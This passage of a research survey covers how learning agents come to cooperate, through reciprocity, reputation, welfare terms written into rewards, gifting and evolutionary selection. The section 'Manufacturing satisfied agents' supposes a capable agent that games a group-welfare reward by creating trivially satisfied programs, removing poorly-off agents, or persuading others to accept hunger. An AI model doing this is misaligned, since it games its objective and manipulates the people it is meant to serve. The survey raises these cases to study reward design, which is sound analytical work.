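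### A mixed pool of partners

These methods required designers to divide agents into fast, short-sighted learners and slow, far-sighted ones. Weis and colleagues showed that ordinary independent learners can fill both roles if they train with a sufficiently varied set of partners. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas with the same payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used. A small recurrent network, which carries a memory of the game so far, chose each move. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies, each defined by five randomly drawn cooperation probabilities. The learner had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves.

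Weis and colleagues tried two training algorithms: a standard policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, and predictive policy improvement, which trained a network to predict the agent's actions, observations and rewards. To choose a move, the agent in the second method used the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then shifted its usual behaviour slightly towards the action with the higher predicted return. The learners came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms. The researchers then separated the process into three steps.

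They began by training an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify the strategy it faced within a few rounds and switch to the best reply. This adaptation took place in the network's memory during the game, so its parameters no longer had to change.

Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to any opponent, the new agent could influence its behavior and learned to extort it. With the standard algorithm, the new agent earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point that steady mutual cooperation yields. With the predictive algorithm, it earned about 0.9, still more than the frozen agent.

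Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other. Within each game, each agent nudged the other towards cooperating, and the updates between games reinforced the change until both cooperated. This happened reliably with the predictive algorithm. With the standard algorithm, the agents at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back into mutual defection.

In the full mixed pool, all these pressures act at once. The fixed strategies keep the learners adaptable, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners, and mutual extortion gives way to cooperation. The agents ended up defecting in two control experiments, which supports this explanation. In one, they received a description of their partner's strategy, or a signal that the partner was another learner, at the start of each game, so they no longer had to infer this from its moves. In the other,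 they trained only against another learner.

The second control matters most for self-play. Agents that met only other learners defected, but the same algorithms produced cooperation when half the partners were random strategies that did not learn. Piche and colleagues found that language models trained by self-play played greedily, which fits this pattern. The comparison is loose, because language models already adapt to their input and their training text contains many kinds of behaviour. Weis and colleagues hope that these two features will make cooperation easier to obtain from large models, but their own evidence comes from small networks in one game.

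The fixed length of that game is another reason for caution. A player that knows which round is the last should defect in it, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. If both players expect this, they should also defect in the round before, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because their small networks treat a game of that length as endless. A more capable agent that kept count might not treat it that way. Researchers are still studying how to keep own-reward learners cooperating without leaving them open to exploitation, and *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) starts from that question.

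### Uncertain loyalties

Baker created variety differently, by making agents unsure who shared their rewards. At the start of each training episode, the program randomly divided the agents into groups whose members shared rewards in random proportions. Each agent saw only a noisy version of these relationships, with its own level of noise. An agent that couldn't tell whether its partner shared its rewards had a reason to watch how the partner behaved.

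Baker's training used social preferences that changed from one episode to the next, whereas other designers write fixed ones into the reward. For testing, Baker switched the social preferences off, so each agent received only its own reward and was given this information. The agents still cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, which shows they had learned to reciprocate.

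In the controls, agents trained without the shared rewards always defected, and reciprocity never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and knew who their teammates were. Reciprocity also required that agents have different information about their relationships and that past versions of the policy sometimes replace the current one. As in the mixed pool, agents learned to respond to partners whose behavior they could not predict.

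Some agents also reciprocated with partners they had never played. In a three-player version, Baker had one agent watch the game until the last round, then play a program it had been watching. The agent usually defected if the program had defected and cooperated if the program had cooperated. Neither the selfish agents nor those trained without uncertainty learned to do this.

Reciprocity between two agents can harm a third. In a simulated world called Oasis, three agents lost health at every step and regained it by eating, but there was enough food for only two of them. Selfish agents fought one another, and deaths were spread fairly evenly. Agents trained with uncertain loyalties died less often and earned more reward, but two of them formed an alliance that kept the third away from the food, and the third suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode.

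### Learned reputation

In a large population, an agent that receives help may never meet the helper again. Helping can still be in the helper's interest if other agents hear about it. Geng and colleagues analysed a norm under which helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. Agents can sustain a policy of helping only partners in good standing if γq > c/b, where q is the chance that a future partner knows the agent's reputation.

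In most earlier work, the designer decided what counted as good behaviour. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces COOPER, a method that lets agents learn this from their own rewards. Each agent kept a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and passed its scores on to its neighbours in a social network. The scores had no fixed meaning, because the agents learned how to update them and how to act on them. At each step, the program paired agents at random for a donation game in which giving lowered the giver's reward by 0.3 and raised the receiver's by 0.5.

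Ten agents in a network with a few well-connected members cooperated 72.6 per cent of the time. With the same amount of training, the rate fell to 39.8 per cent for 30 agents and 33.6 per cent for 60. Song and colleagues suspect that information about reputations spread too slowly in the larger networks, where it had to pass through more intermediaries. This could matter because, under Geng's condition, with these payoffs and the discount factor of 0.99 that Song and colleagues used, giving benefits an agent overall only if a future partner knows its reputation at least 61 per cent of the time. When the ten agents could misreport the scores they passed on, cooperation dropped to 47 per cent.

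In a network where everyone was connected, agents learned to lower a partner's score after it cooperated and raise it after it defected, and to cooperate with partners that had high scores. People would not recognise this norm as rewarding kindness. Two agents following it alternate between both cooperating and both defecting, earning 0.2 each in one round and 0 in the next. An agent that defects when it should cooperate gets 0.5, then loses 0.3 in the next round while its partner gains, for the same total of 0.2. Song and colleagues conclude that the norm is stable, but the incentive to cooperate is weak, because in this example an agent that discounts later rewards at all does slightly better by deviating.

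### Partners who can never repay

Reciprocity gives an agent no reason to help those who can do nothing for it. Suppose that helping costs the helper c, and that with probability ρ it brings back something worth b to the helper in the next round. Helping then pays only if

γρb > c

If the partner always repays, ρ is 1. If repayment depends on reputation, ρ is the chance that a future partner knows about the help. For a recipient that cannot repay, retaliate or influence what anyone else does, ρ is 0 and no amount of patience makes helping worthwhile. The condition does not include how much the recipient would benefit. The objection becomes serious if AI systems become so capable that people can neither reward nor punish them.

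The experiments contain mild versions of this problem. Weis and colleagues found that their agents defected at a high rate against a partner once they had identified it as a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. Baker's allied agents shut out the third agent in Oasis. In a mixed population, a COOPER agent cooperated a little less with partners that always cooperated than with partners that would punish it. All these partners could do something for the agent, so the experiments only approximate the case of recipients who cannot repay at all.

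The best reply is that very few acts go unobserved. The COOPER agent could have exploited the unconditional cooperators completely, since they never retaliated. It held back because agents that do retaliate would have found out. A selfish agent may treat the powerless well to keep the trust of the powerful. This protects the powerless only if someone observes the act and the observers care how the powerless fare. A learned norm does not guarantee that they care, since it may permit exploiting outsiders.

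A self-interested agent may also help those who can't repay it if it can't tell them from those who can. If helping lowers its reward by 1 and repayment raises it by 3, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should help a stranger who has an even chance of being able to repay, because the expected return is 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.35, which is more than 1. But this argument weakens as the agent gets better at telling the two kinds of stranger apart, and the training that made Weis's agents cooperate also made them good at telling partners apart.

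Self-interest might also lead people to choose agents that promote each other's welfare. In a 2020 draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché treat the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the owners of two agents. Their algorithm maximises the two players' combined welfare. If it detects that the other player has departed from this plan, it punishes that player for a limited time and then returns to cooperating. They prove that, under certain assumptions, neither owner can gain by submitting a different algorithm, so even selfish owners would have a reason to deploy this one. But the arrangement covers only people who have an agent to deploy, and bystanders have no way to punish anyone for leaving them out.

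### What the agents have learned

Most of these agents have no social preference, because their rewards never included anyone else's. Baker's agents had one during training but not during testing. LOLA agents and those trained by Meulemans and colleagues cooperate instrumentally. Training updates strengthened their cooperation because of what partners did in return. Weis's agents show a sophisticated form of instrumental cooperation, in which they stop helping when a partner does not respond, even with their parameters frozen.

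Habit plays a part as well. In predictive policy improvement, the probability of an action is proportional to

(usual probability of the action) × e^(β × predicted return)

where β is 0.01. An advantage of 10 points in predicted return therefore raises an action's odds by only about 10 per cent. Most of what the agent does at any moment repeats its past behaviour, and its own return shapes that behaviour gradually over many rounds of training. Baker's agents may also have carried habits from episodes with shared rewards into the selfish test, although these habits were at least conditional on how the partner behaved.

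None of this requires an agent to care about its partner. A network that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma must predict what its partner will do, but it does not have to represent how well the partner is doing. Even cooperation that ignores the partner's past behaviour can be selfish. Geng and colleagues studied a donation game in which any defection degraded the shared environment and made later help less valuable. The agents learned to cooperate in every state of the environment, without any information about their partners, because doing so protected their own future rewards.

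These experiments do not rule out care for the partner either. In the prisoner's dilemma and the donation game, helping always lowers the helper's own reward. An agent with a slight preference for its partner's good, too weak to outweigh that loss, would behave exactly like one with no such preference.

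## The view that others' welfare must be written into the reward

Reciprocal help pays only when γρb > c, where the helper gives up c for a chance ρ of getting back b, so the recipient's own benefit plays no part. A designer can add that benefit to the reward. If the recipient gains B, and the agent's reward includes that gain with a welfare weight of w, helping pays when

γρb + wB > c

For a recipient that cannot reciprocate, ρ is 0, so with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, any weight above 1/3 is enough. Proponents of the third view think concern for others becomes reliable only with a term like wB, because that term doesn't depend on what the other agent can do in return. Byrnes argues from the sceptical side but reaches much the same conclusion, that the reward function has to contain the drive for kindness. The hard part is deciding exactly what the term should contain.

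### Four formulas

The simplest choice is a weighted sum, in which agent 1 trains on r₁ + w·r₂. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, write it as

(1 − λ)·r₁ + λ·r₂

where λ is the agent's level of prosociality. The two forms rank actions in the same order when w = λ/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 corresponds to a welfare weight of 1. At λ = 1 the agent ignores its own reward entirely.

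OpenAI used a team version in OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Each of its five players had its own reward, and a parameter called team spirit (τ) blended this with the team's average:

(1 − τ)·rᵢ + τ·(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)/5

The average includes the player's own reward, so team spirit overstates how much each teammate counts. The welfare weight on a teammate, relative to the player's own reward, is τ/(5 − 4τ). At τ = 0.5, a teammate's reward counts a sixth as much as the player's own, and the two count equally only at τ = 1.

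Inequity aversion penalises differences between agents. Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind brought it into reinforcement learning from behavioural economics in 2018. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, restate their formula, which for a group of N agents is

rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Each e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards gradually fade, and the sums run over all the other agents. The weight α sets the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, an exploiter receives 5 − 5β and its victim −5α, while equal outcomes keep their original payoffs. If β is above 0.4, an agent does best by matching what its partner does. Exploiting a cooperator is then worth less than the 3 points from cooperating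 with it, and cooperating with a defector is worth at most 0, against 1 for defecting, however large the weights are.

McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, a measure from social psychology. The agent compares the average reward of the others, r̄, with its own, and expresses the proportion as an angle φ:

φ = arctan(r̄ / rᵢ)

The agent then trains on rᵢ − k·|φ* − φ|, where φ* is its target angle and k sets how strongly it is penalized for missing that target. A target of 0° favours keeping everything, 45° favours equal shares and 90° favours leaving everything to others. The angle is 45° whether everyone receives 1 point or 100, so this penalty alone gives the agent no reason to make the whole group better off. Mohamed and colleagues use the same name for a weighted sum whose weights are the cosine and sine of the angle, so readers can't tell from the name which formula an experiment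 used.

### How large the weight has to be

In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, raising an agent's probability of cooperating changed its own expected payoff at a rate of −(1 + q) and its partner's at 4 − q, where q is the partner's probability of cooperating. With a welfare weight, the slope becomes

−(1 + q) + w(4 − q)

Against a partner that always defects, an agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 4, so cooperating raises the agent's weighted reward if w is above 1/4. Against a partner that always cooperates, the agent loses 2 points and its partner gains 3, so w must be above 2/3. Training therefore favours defection against either partner when w is below 1/4 and cooperation against either when w is above 2/3. (In Peysakhovich and Lerer's notation, the two thresholds are λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4.) The table gives the agent's weighted payoff.

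| Welfare weight | Both cooperate | Only the agent cooperates | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

When the welfare weight w is between the two thresholds, cooperating is the better choice only while q, the other agent's probability of cooperating, is below (4w − 1)/(1 + w), which is 2/3 when w = 0.5. The agent's best choice is then to cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator. The outcome depends on the form of self-play. A single network playing both sides settles where each copy cooperates two-thirds of the time and averages about 2.56 points, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. With two separate networks, if one happens to cooperate slightly more, the other gains by defecting more, which gives the first more reason to cooperate. They end with one agent always cooperating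 for 0 points and the other always defecting for 5, so a moderate welfare weight can produce steady exploitation even though both agents have the same regard for each other.

The temptation to defect differs between games, so the necessary weight does too. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, measure it with a quantity that Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer introduced in 2012. They add s times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest s at which some equilibrium of the altered game also gives the highest possible total. If a player exploited by its partner gets 0, this is

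(T − R)/(2R − T)

where T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and R the payoff for mutual cooperation. Axelrod's payoffs give (5 − 3)/(6 − 5) = 2. The total includes the player's own payoff, so at s = 2 the player counts its own payoff three times and its partner's twice, which is a welfare weight of 2/3, as before. Raising the temptation from 5 to 5.5 lifts the level from 2 to 5.

Larger games have no payoff table to put into the formula. Roesch and colleagues propose finding every situation in which two players face a dilemma and taking the highest level among them, so a single opportunity for severe exploitation determines the level of the whole game. They could not compute this for Cleanup and Harvest, two apple-gathering games, so they set s by hand. Total reward improved noticeably at s = 100, where each agent weighs the others' rewards almost exactly as much as its own.

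McKee and colleagues also found that moderate regard for others added little to the total reward. In HarvestPatch, populations in which every agent had a target of 0° collected about 588 points an episode, compared with 666 at 45° and 1,553 at 90°. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, the totals were about −10, 1 and 564. Uniform altruists had the distribution problem described earlier, because each agent aimed to leave the reward to others but some agent had to take it. Mixed populations with an average target of 75° did much better in Cleanup, collecting 1,939 points and scoring 0.87 on an equality scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.41 for the uniform altruists. Within two mixed populations that did well, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and more often left the last apple in a patch, so the term changed recognisable behaviour as well as the totals.

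### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

Regard for others can also benefit the agent that has it. In a stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer gave each player 2 points for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Hunting together is the best joint outcome and an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But foraging separately is also an equilibrium, and selfish learners often end up there. If an agent doubts that its partner will hunt, it forages, and the partner then learns to doubt it as well.

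A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability of at least (1 − g)/(2 − g). If an agent that hunts alone loses 6 points, this threshold is 87.5 per cent. Using the weighted sum in the same calculation divides the threshold by 1 + w, so an agent with a welfare weight of 1 should hunt at about 44 per cent. Foraging is less attractive to this agent because it might leave the partner to hunt alone.

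Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either agent more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs that lead both to hunt. In their simulations, one prosocial agent helped a pair almost as much as two did. The partner stayed selfish but learned that hunting had become safe. Since the pair then earned more, an owner who cares only about their own agent's points could have reason to make it prosocial.

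The advantage shrank in larger groups. When five agents played in a star-shaped network, making only the central one prosocial greatly improved the group's chances of hunting, but in a network where everyone played everyone, one prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, five players each chose how much effort to contribute, and the lowest contribution determined what the whole group earned. Coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial. In a grid version where the stag chased the nearest player, agents exploring at random rarely reached the stag together, so even a prosocial agent with a selfish partner learned to keep away from it.

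### Gifts

Changing an agent's reward function requires someone with the authority to do it. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, left the agents selfish and let them give reward away. In a group of N, an agent that gives gᵢ receives

rᵢ − gᵢ + (the sum of the others' gifts)/(N − 1)

so gifts move reward around without creating any. They trained pairs in stag hunts 1,024 times for each condition, with gifts of 10 points available. The table shows how often both agents ended up hunting.

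| Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower risk, since a gift can cover the loss from hunting alone. But the players move simultaneously, so a gift doesn't change which action is better for its recipient, and gifts must help by changing how the agents learn. Wang and colleagues also prove that nobody gives at a deterministic equilibrium of a single-round game, because a player always does better by withholding a gift. The agents learn to hunt together and stop giving, so they end up no more generous than before.

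In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduced LASE, which computes how much to give from how a partner has behaved. The agent estimates the value of its situation given what everyone just did. It then estimates what that value would have been, on average, over the actions it thought the partner might take. The partner's share of the agent's reward is

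(actual value − expected value) / ((N − 1) × (best value − worst value))

where best and worst cover everything the partner could have done. A negative result counts as zero. Suppose there are two agents, the partner's cooperation makes the situation worth 10 and its defection would have made it worth 4. If the agent thought the two equally likely, it expected 7, and it gives away (10 − 7)/(10 − 4), or half, of its reward.

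The gift adds part of whatever the giver earns to the recipient's training reward, so the recipient benefits when the giver does well. The share also depends on how unexpected the partner's cooperation is, so a partner whose cooperation the agent fully expects receives nothing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a mild temptation to defect (a reward of 1.2 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation), two LASE agents cooperated with a probability of about 0.93. The probability may have stayed below 1 because the gifts shrink as cooperation becomes predictable.

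LASE deals with exploitation better than a fixed weight does. In a four-player version of Cleanup, Kong and colleagues placed one agent trained with LASE among three programs: one that always cleaned, one that always gathered apples and one that moved at random. The agent gave more to the cleaner than to the apple-gatherer. In a second test, it played with three selfish learners. Its gifts induced one of them to clean, while it and the other two ate apples. An agent trained on the whole group's reward raised the group's total by a similar amount, but it did all the cleaning and received no reward. LASE protects the giver, but it gives nothing to an agent whose actions never improve the giver's prospects, however badly off that agent is, even though the welfare term was meant to help such agents.

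### When the other's reward is unknown

All the social preferences described so far depend directly on the other agents' rewards. A simulator can supply these rewards, but a person or another company's robot usually cannot, so designers need a substitute.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, reward a helper for increasing the choices open to another agent, the leader. They reason that most goals are easier to reach with more options. The most direct measure counts the states that the leader could reach within n steps. A second uses the entropy of the leader's future state,

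−Σ p(s) · log p(s)

which is high when many states are about equally likely. The cheapest uses the entropy of the leader's next action. A leader equally likely to move in any of four directions scores 2 bits, and one certain to go left scores 0.

The researchers first trained the leader, then froze it and trained the helper. In a small grid world, the helper learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, which let the leader reach an apple. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand beside an apple together to collect it, the helper did about as well as one trained on the leader's actual reward. In a game of tag it did better, protecting the leader from its pursuers. The researchers suggest that the choice-based reward gave the helper feedback at every step, while the leader's actual reward changed only when a pursuer caught the leader.

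The same measure could make the helper obstructive. When the apple lay at the end of a corridor and the helper looked only a few steps ahead, it blocked the entrance, because a leader inside the corridor would have few places to go. Looking further ahead solved the problem in that map, but a helper could still make the same mistake wherever a valuable goal requires giving up options, as most commitments do. The next-action measure has a stranger flaw, which is that it scores an indecisive leader above a decisive one. The helpers had no competing task and lost nothing by helping, so the experiments tested whether the proxy leads to useful help, but not whether it still does when helping conflicts with self-interest.

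In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does. It then applies this prediction to what another agent observes and does, and uses the resulting estimate of that agent's reward in an ordinary social preference. For example, an agent that has learned that apples are worth 1 point credits its neighbour with 1 point for eating one. The estimate can enter the agent's reward, or it can adjust how strongly an update reinforces each action while the reward stays the same.

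The tests used three games, with eight fresh training runs for each selected method. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents had to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that those at the door could earn 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to pull it. The best self-referenced agents reached the maximum total of 17 points, as did agents that could see everyone's true rewards. The self-referenced agents also did about as well as those agents in Cleanup. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples uneaten, they collected twice as much as selfish agents but less than agents that could see the true rewards.

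This proxy fails when agents value things differently. If the neighbour is allergic to apples, the agent still counts the neighbour's apples as a gain. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup, cooperation survived, but those two ate about as many apples as everyone else. Agents given the true rewards did no better at directing apples to those who valued them most, so the proxy was not the only obstacle. Partial vision caused a more severe failure. With a full view, inequity-averse agents did well if they also estimated what others were about to earn, because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples will soon grow for it. When agents could see only the area around them, they misjudged the others' prospects and cooperation collapsed.

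Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes something similar for language models. The model writes a reply, predicts how the other person would respond, swaps the names in the conversation and trains on the reward it would have received in that person's place. Hewson acknowledges that this assumes other people want what the model wants. A model trained to seek approval would assume the user wants approval too. The paper reports no experiment, so the evidence that writing others' welfare into the reward works still comes almost entirely from small networks in games.

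### Exploitation, noise and scale

Other agents can exploit an agent whose welfare weight is fixed. With w = 1, an agent facing a constant defector in the prisoner's dilemma keeps cooperating, because cooperating yields a combined 5 points and defecting yields 2. The agent earns nothing, and the defector has no reason to change. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend conditionally cooperative strategies in such games. LASE and inequity aversion also protect the agent, but they do so by making its help depend on what the other agent does or has. A compromise would keep a small weight for everyone and add more for those who cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fixed part would have to stay below 1/4, since above that level the agent still cooperates with a constant defector.

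Adding other agents' rewards also makes learning noisier, as Peysakhovich and Lerer point out, because most of what happens to the others is unrelated to the agent's latest action but still enters the update. If five agents have independent rewards that vary equally, and one agent counts the other four's rewards in full, the variance of its training signal is multiplied by five. That agent then needs about five times as much experience to measure the effect of an action equally well. OpenAI kept team spirit low early in training, while players learned basic skills, and raised it later. Averaging over the others reduces both the noise and the signal. Mohamed and colleagues found that their method of adjusting updates fell further behind as groups grew, because each agent had a smaller effect on the average.

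Reward scales are harder to fix, because the effect of a welfare weight depends on the units of reward. If a designer records the partner's rewards in units ten times as large, so that 5 points becomes 0.5, the threshold for reliable cooperation rises from 2/3 to about 6.7. An agent with w = 1 now defects, even though nothing about the partner has changed.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. LIO, a method in which agents learn how much to reward one another, produced high cooperation with the original payoffs but lost much of it when the researchers multiplied every payoff by the same factor. Inequity aversion failed at both scales, but this is stronger evidence against the settings used than against inequity aversion itself. The penalty weight for being ahead was 0.05, which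 in a single round took only 0.15 points from an exploiter that gained 1 point by defecting. The weight would have had to exceed 1/3 to outweigh that gain.

Their own method, DRIVE, has agents report their rewards and exchange the differences. When one agent steadily exploits another, the two in effect swap payoffs. With Axelrod's numbers, the exploiter would get 0 and the victim 5, so cooperating gives an agent a higher reward whether its partner cooperates or defects. This remains true if everyone's payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number. DRIVE maintained cooperation while the researchers varied the rewards during training, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. But it depends on truthful reports, and its guarantee covers only changes that affect all agents equally. It doesn't show how to compare two agents whose rewards were in different units from the start.

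Logarithms offer a partial answer. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, replace the weighted sum with

log r₁ + w · log r₂

Multiplying the partner's rewards by ten now only adds a constant, so it doesn't change any choices. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when w reaches (log T − log R)/(log R − log S), where S is the payoff to an exploited cooperator. All payoffs have to be positive, so Axelrod's need a constant added, and the threshold depends on that constant. Adding 1 puts it at about 0.29, and adding 10 puts it at about 0.55. Under the weighted sum it would be 2/3 in both cases. The designer no longer has to choose a common unit but has to decide what level of welfare counts as zero.

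### Who counts, and how much

With more than two agents, the designer has to choose between adding the others' rewards and averaging them. Suppose an act lowers the agent's own reward by 1 point and raises one other agent's by 3, and w is 1. In a group of five, an agent that uses the sum counts the full 3 points, so it helps. If it uses the average, it divides the 3 points by the four other agents and counts only 0.75, so it doesn't help. But in a very large group, as Peysakhovich and Lerer note, an agent that uses the sum practically ignores its own reward.

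Anyone left out of the reward formula has a weight of zero. An agent rewarded for its group's total would take 100 points from an outsider to gain 1 for the group, if nothing else stopped it. OpenAI Five's reward subtracted the opposing team's average reward, which gave opponents a negative weight. That makes sense in a contest, but it means that a high team spirit setting doesn't indicate regard for anyone outside the team. Hewson raises the same concern about a model that is kind only to its user, who might ask it to harm a third party.

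A sum of welfare also leaves out who bears the losses. Xu and colleagues give the example of a healthy person who must donate a kidney to a stranger because the stranger gains more than the donor loses. Mohamed and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Cleanup. Agents rewarded for the others' true average collected about 1,530 apples between them, the highest total, but the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. Self-referenced agents averse to inequity collected about 12 per cent less, and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and took a fifth of the apples. The first group's larger harvest doesn't seem to make it more considerate.

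Penalising inequality can backfire, because an agent that loses reward by being behind can gain by pulling others down. In Commons Harvest, which has the same penalty beam as HarvestPatch, inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their average total reward was −1,935. Penalising an agent only for being ahead would avoid this motive but leave it less protected against exploiters.

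### Manufacturing satisfied agents

A more capable agent might find that the easiest way to increase others' welfare, as the reward function measures it, is to create more agents. Suppose an agent trains on the total reward of everyone in its environment, and ten agents receive 5 points each. If it can create 1,000 simple programs that each receive 1 point for staying still, the total rises from 50 to 1,050, even though the original ten gain nothing and may lose resources to the newcomers.

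Using the average removes the incentive to add the new programs, since they would lower it from 5 to about 1.04. But removing an agent can also raise the average. If nine agents receive 5 points and the tenth receives 1, removing the tenth raises the average from 4.6 to 5. Under either rule, the agent could also change what others want without adding or removing anyone. If it loses 1 point every day by feeding a neighbour, but only 5 points once by persuading the neighbour to be content with hunger, persuasion leaves it with more points after the fifth day.

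One reply is to fix in advance which agents count, and to judge any change in their preferences by the preferences they had before it. This rules out the crude cases, but it gives no weight to anyone born later, and it treats a person who learns to love music from a good teacher much like a person manipulated by a machine. The designer could instead forbid particular methods, such as making copies or tampering with reward signals, but would have to anticipate them.

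Others question whether a trained agent would pursue the formula so literally. Training on group reward would reinforce habits such as keeping other agents alive long before the agent could manufacture new ones, and an agent guided by those habits might have no interest in a larger total. Human altruism is a collection of such habits, and many people care about others without wanting to maximise a sum. Sceptics reply that this is not reassuring, since most people would destroy a nest of beetles that stood in the way of something they wanted. The fifth view concerns whether concern for others trained by a shared reward can outlast that reward. The objection still holds for a designer who relies on the reward alone, because the formula does rank the manufactured population higher.

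### What a complete specification must state

The instruction "Reward the agent for others' welfare" leaves most of the decisions open. The table lists these decisions, with one possible answer to each for the two agents in the field, which can share food.

| The specification must state | Possible answer for the food-sharing agents |
|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | Every agent in the field, including any that arrive later by themselves |
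| What measures it | Whether each agent has eaten enough for its own needs, as estimated from its condition |
| The unit and the zero point | 1 for a full day's food, 0 for none |
| The weight on each other agent | 0.8, whether there is one neighbour or ten |
| How the weight responds to bad conduct | It falls to 0.2 towards an agent that steals, and never lower |
| How to combine different agents' welfare | A sum in which a meal counts for more the hungrier its recipient is |
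| The period that counts | The whole season, so that an agent busy planting doesn't look poor |
| What to do when the estimate is uncertain | Offer food and let the neighbour refuse it |
| Which changes earn no credit | Creating or removing agents, altering their appetites, or interfering with the measurement |

The last row could stay blank for the experiments because their environments fixed the number of agents and what each one found rewarding. Agents that can write programs or persuade people could change both, so their designer has to fill it in.

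## The view that selection can produce social motives

A designer who fills in every row of that table can still get one wrong. Human compassion arose through natural selection, without a designer, and supporters of a fourth view think AI developers could use a similar process. Developers would let many versions of the social part of the reward compete, instead of specifying it themselves, and keep the versions whose agents do best.

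### Learning inside selection

This process has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns from its reward. The much slower outer loop compares agents after they have learned, copies the reward functions of the successful ones with small random changes, and discards the rest. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* finds the same pattern in many systems, where a slow outer process that measures what ultimately matters, such as death or bankruptcy, constrains a fast inner process that learns efficiently but may be pursuing the wrong thing.

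Animals need the inner loop because they cannot learn from their own deaths, and they reproduce too late for reproductive success to guide which berries they eat. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution instead gave the brain many specific training signals, including some for social bonding.

An outer loop that selects reward functions only by an agent's own success can still favour a reward for helping others, because the inner loop that trains the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by feeding a neighbour, who gains 3 points and gives the agent 3 points thirty steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, those later points are worth only about 0.13 at the moment of the gift, so training on the agent's own reward eliminates giving. With a welfare weight of 0.5, the agent is also rewarded for half the neighbour's gain, so giving yields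 a net reward of 0.5 immediately. The outer loop sums the agent's own points over the whole season without discounting. Each gift adds 2 points to that total, so the welfare weight is kept.

Selection can favour a weight on others' welfare even if nobody reciprocates, provided that givers tend to meet other givers. Suppose a giver loses 1 point and its partner gains 3. Half the agents have a welfare weight of 0.5 and give, the other half have a weight of 0 and don't, and each agent meets one partner. If pairs form at random, half of all partners are givers, so givers average −1 + 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 points and the others average 1.5, and the weight dies out. If agents always meet their own kind, givers earn 2 points and the others 0, so the weight spreads. The outer loop selects only on points, not on any satisfaction givers take in their partners' gains.

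### Relatives, groups and partners

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the general condition in 1964. Selection favours a tendency to help when

relatedness × benefit to the recipient > cost to the helper

Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's version of the relevant gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the recipient 3, the benefit counts as 1.5 for a sibling and 0.375 for a cousin, so helping siblings spreads and helping cousins does not. Helping cousins would spread only if it gave more than 8. In the example of the givers, relatedness was 0 when pairs formed at random and 1 when both members of each pair were the same type, and the weight would spread at any relatedness above 1/3.

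In kin selection, the helper and the recipient share the gene for helping because they share ancestors. The helper doesn't need to recognise its relatives if animals stay close to where they were born, because most of its neighbours will be relatives.

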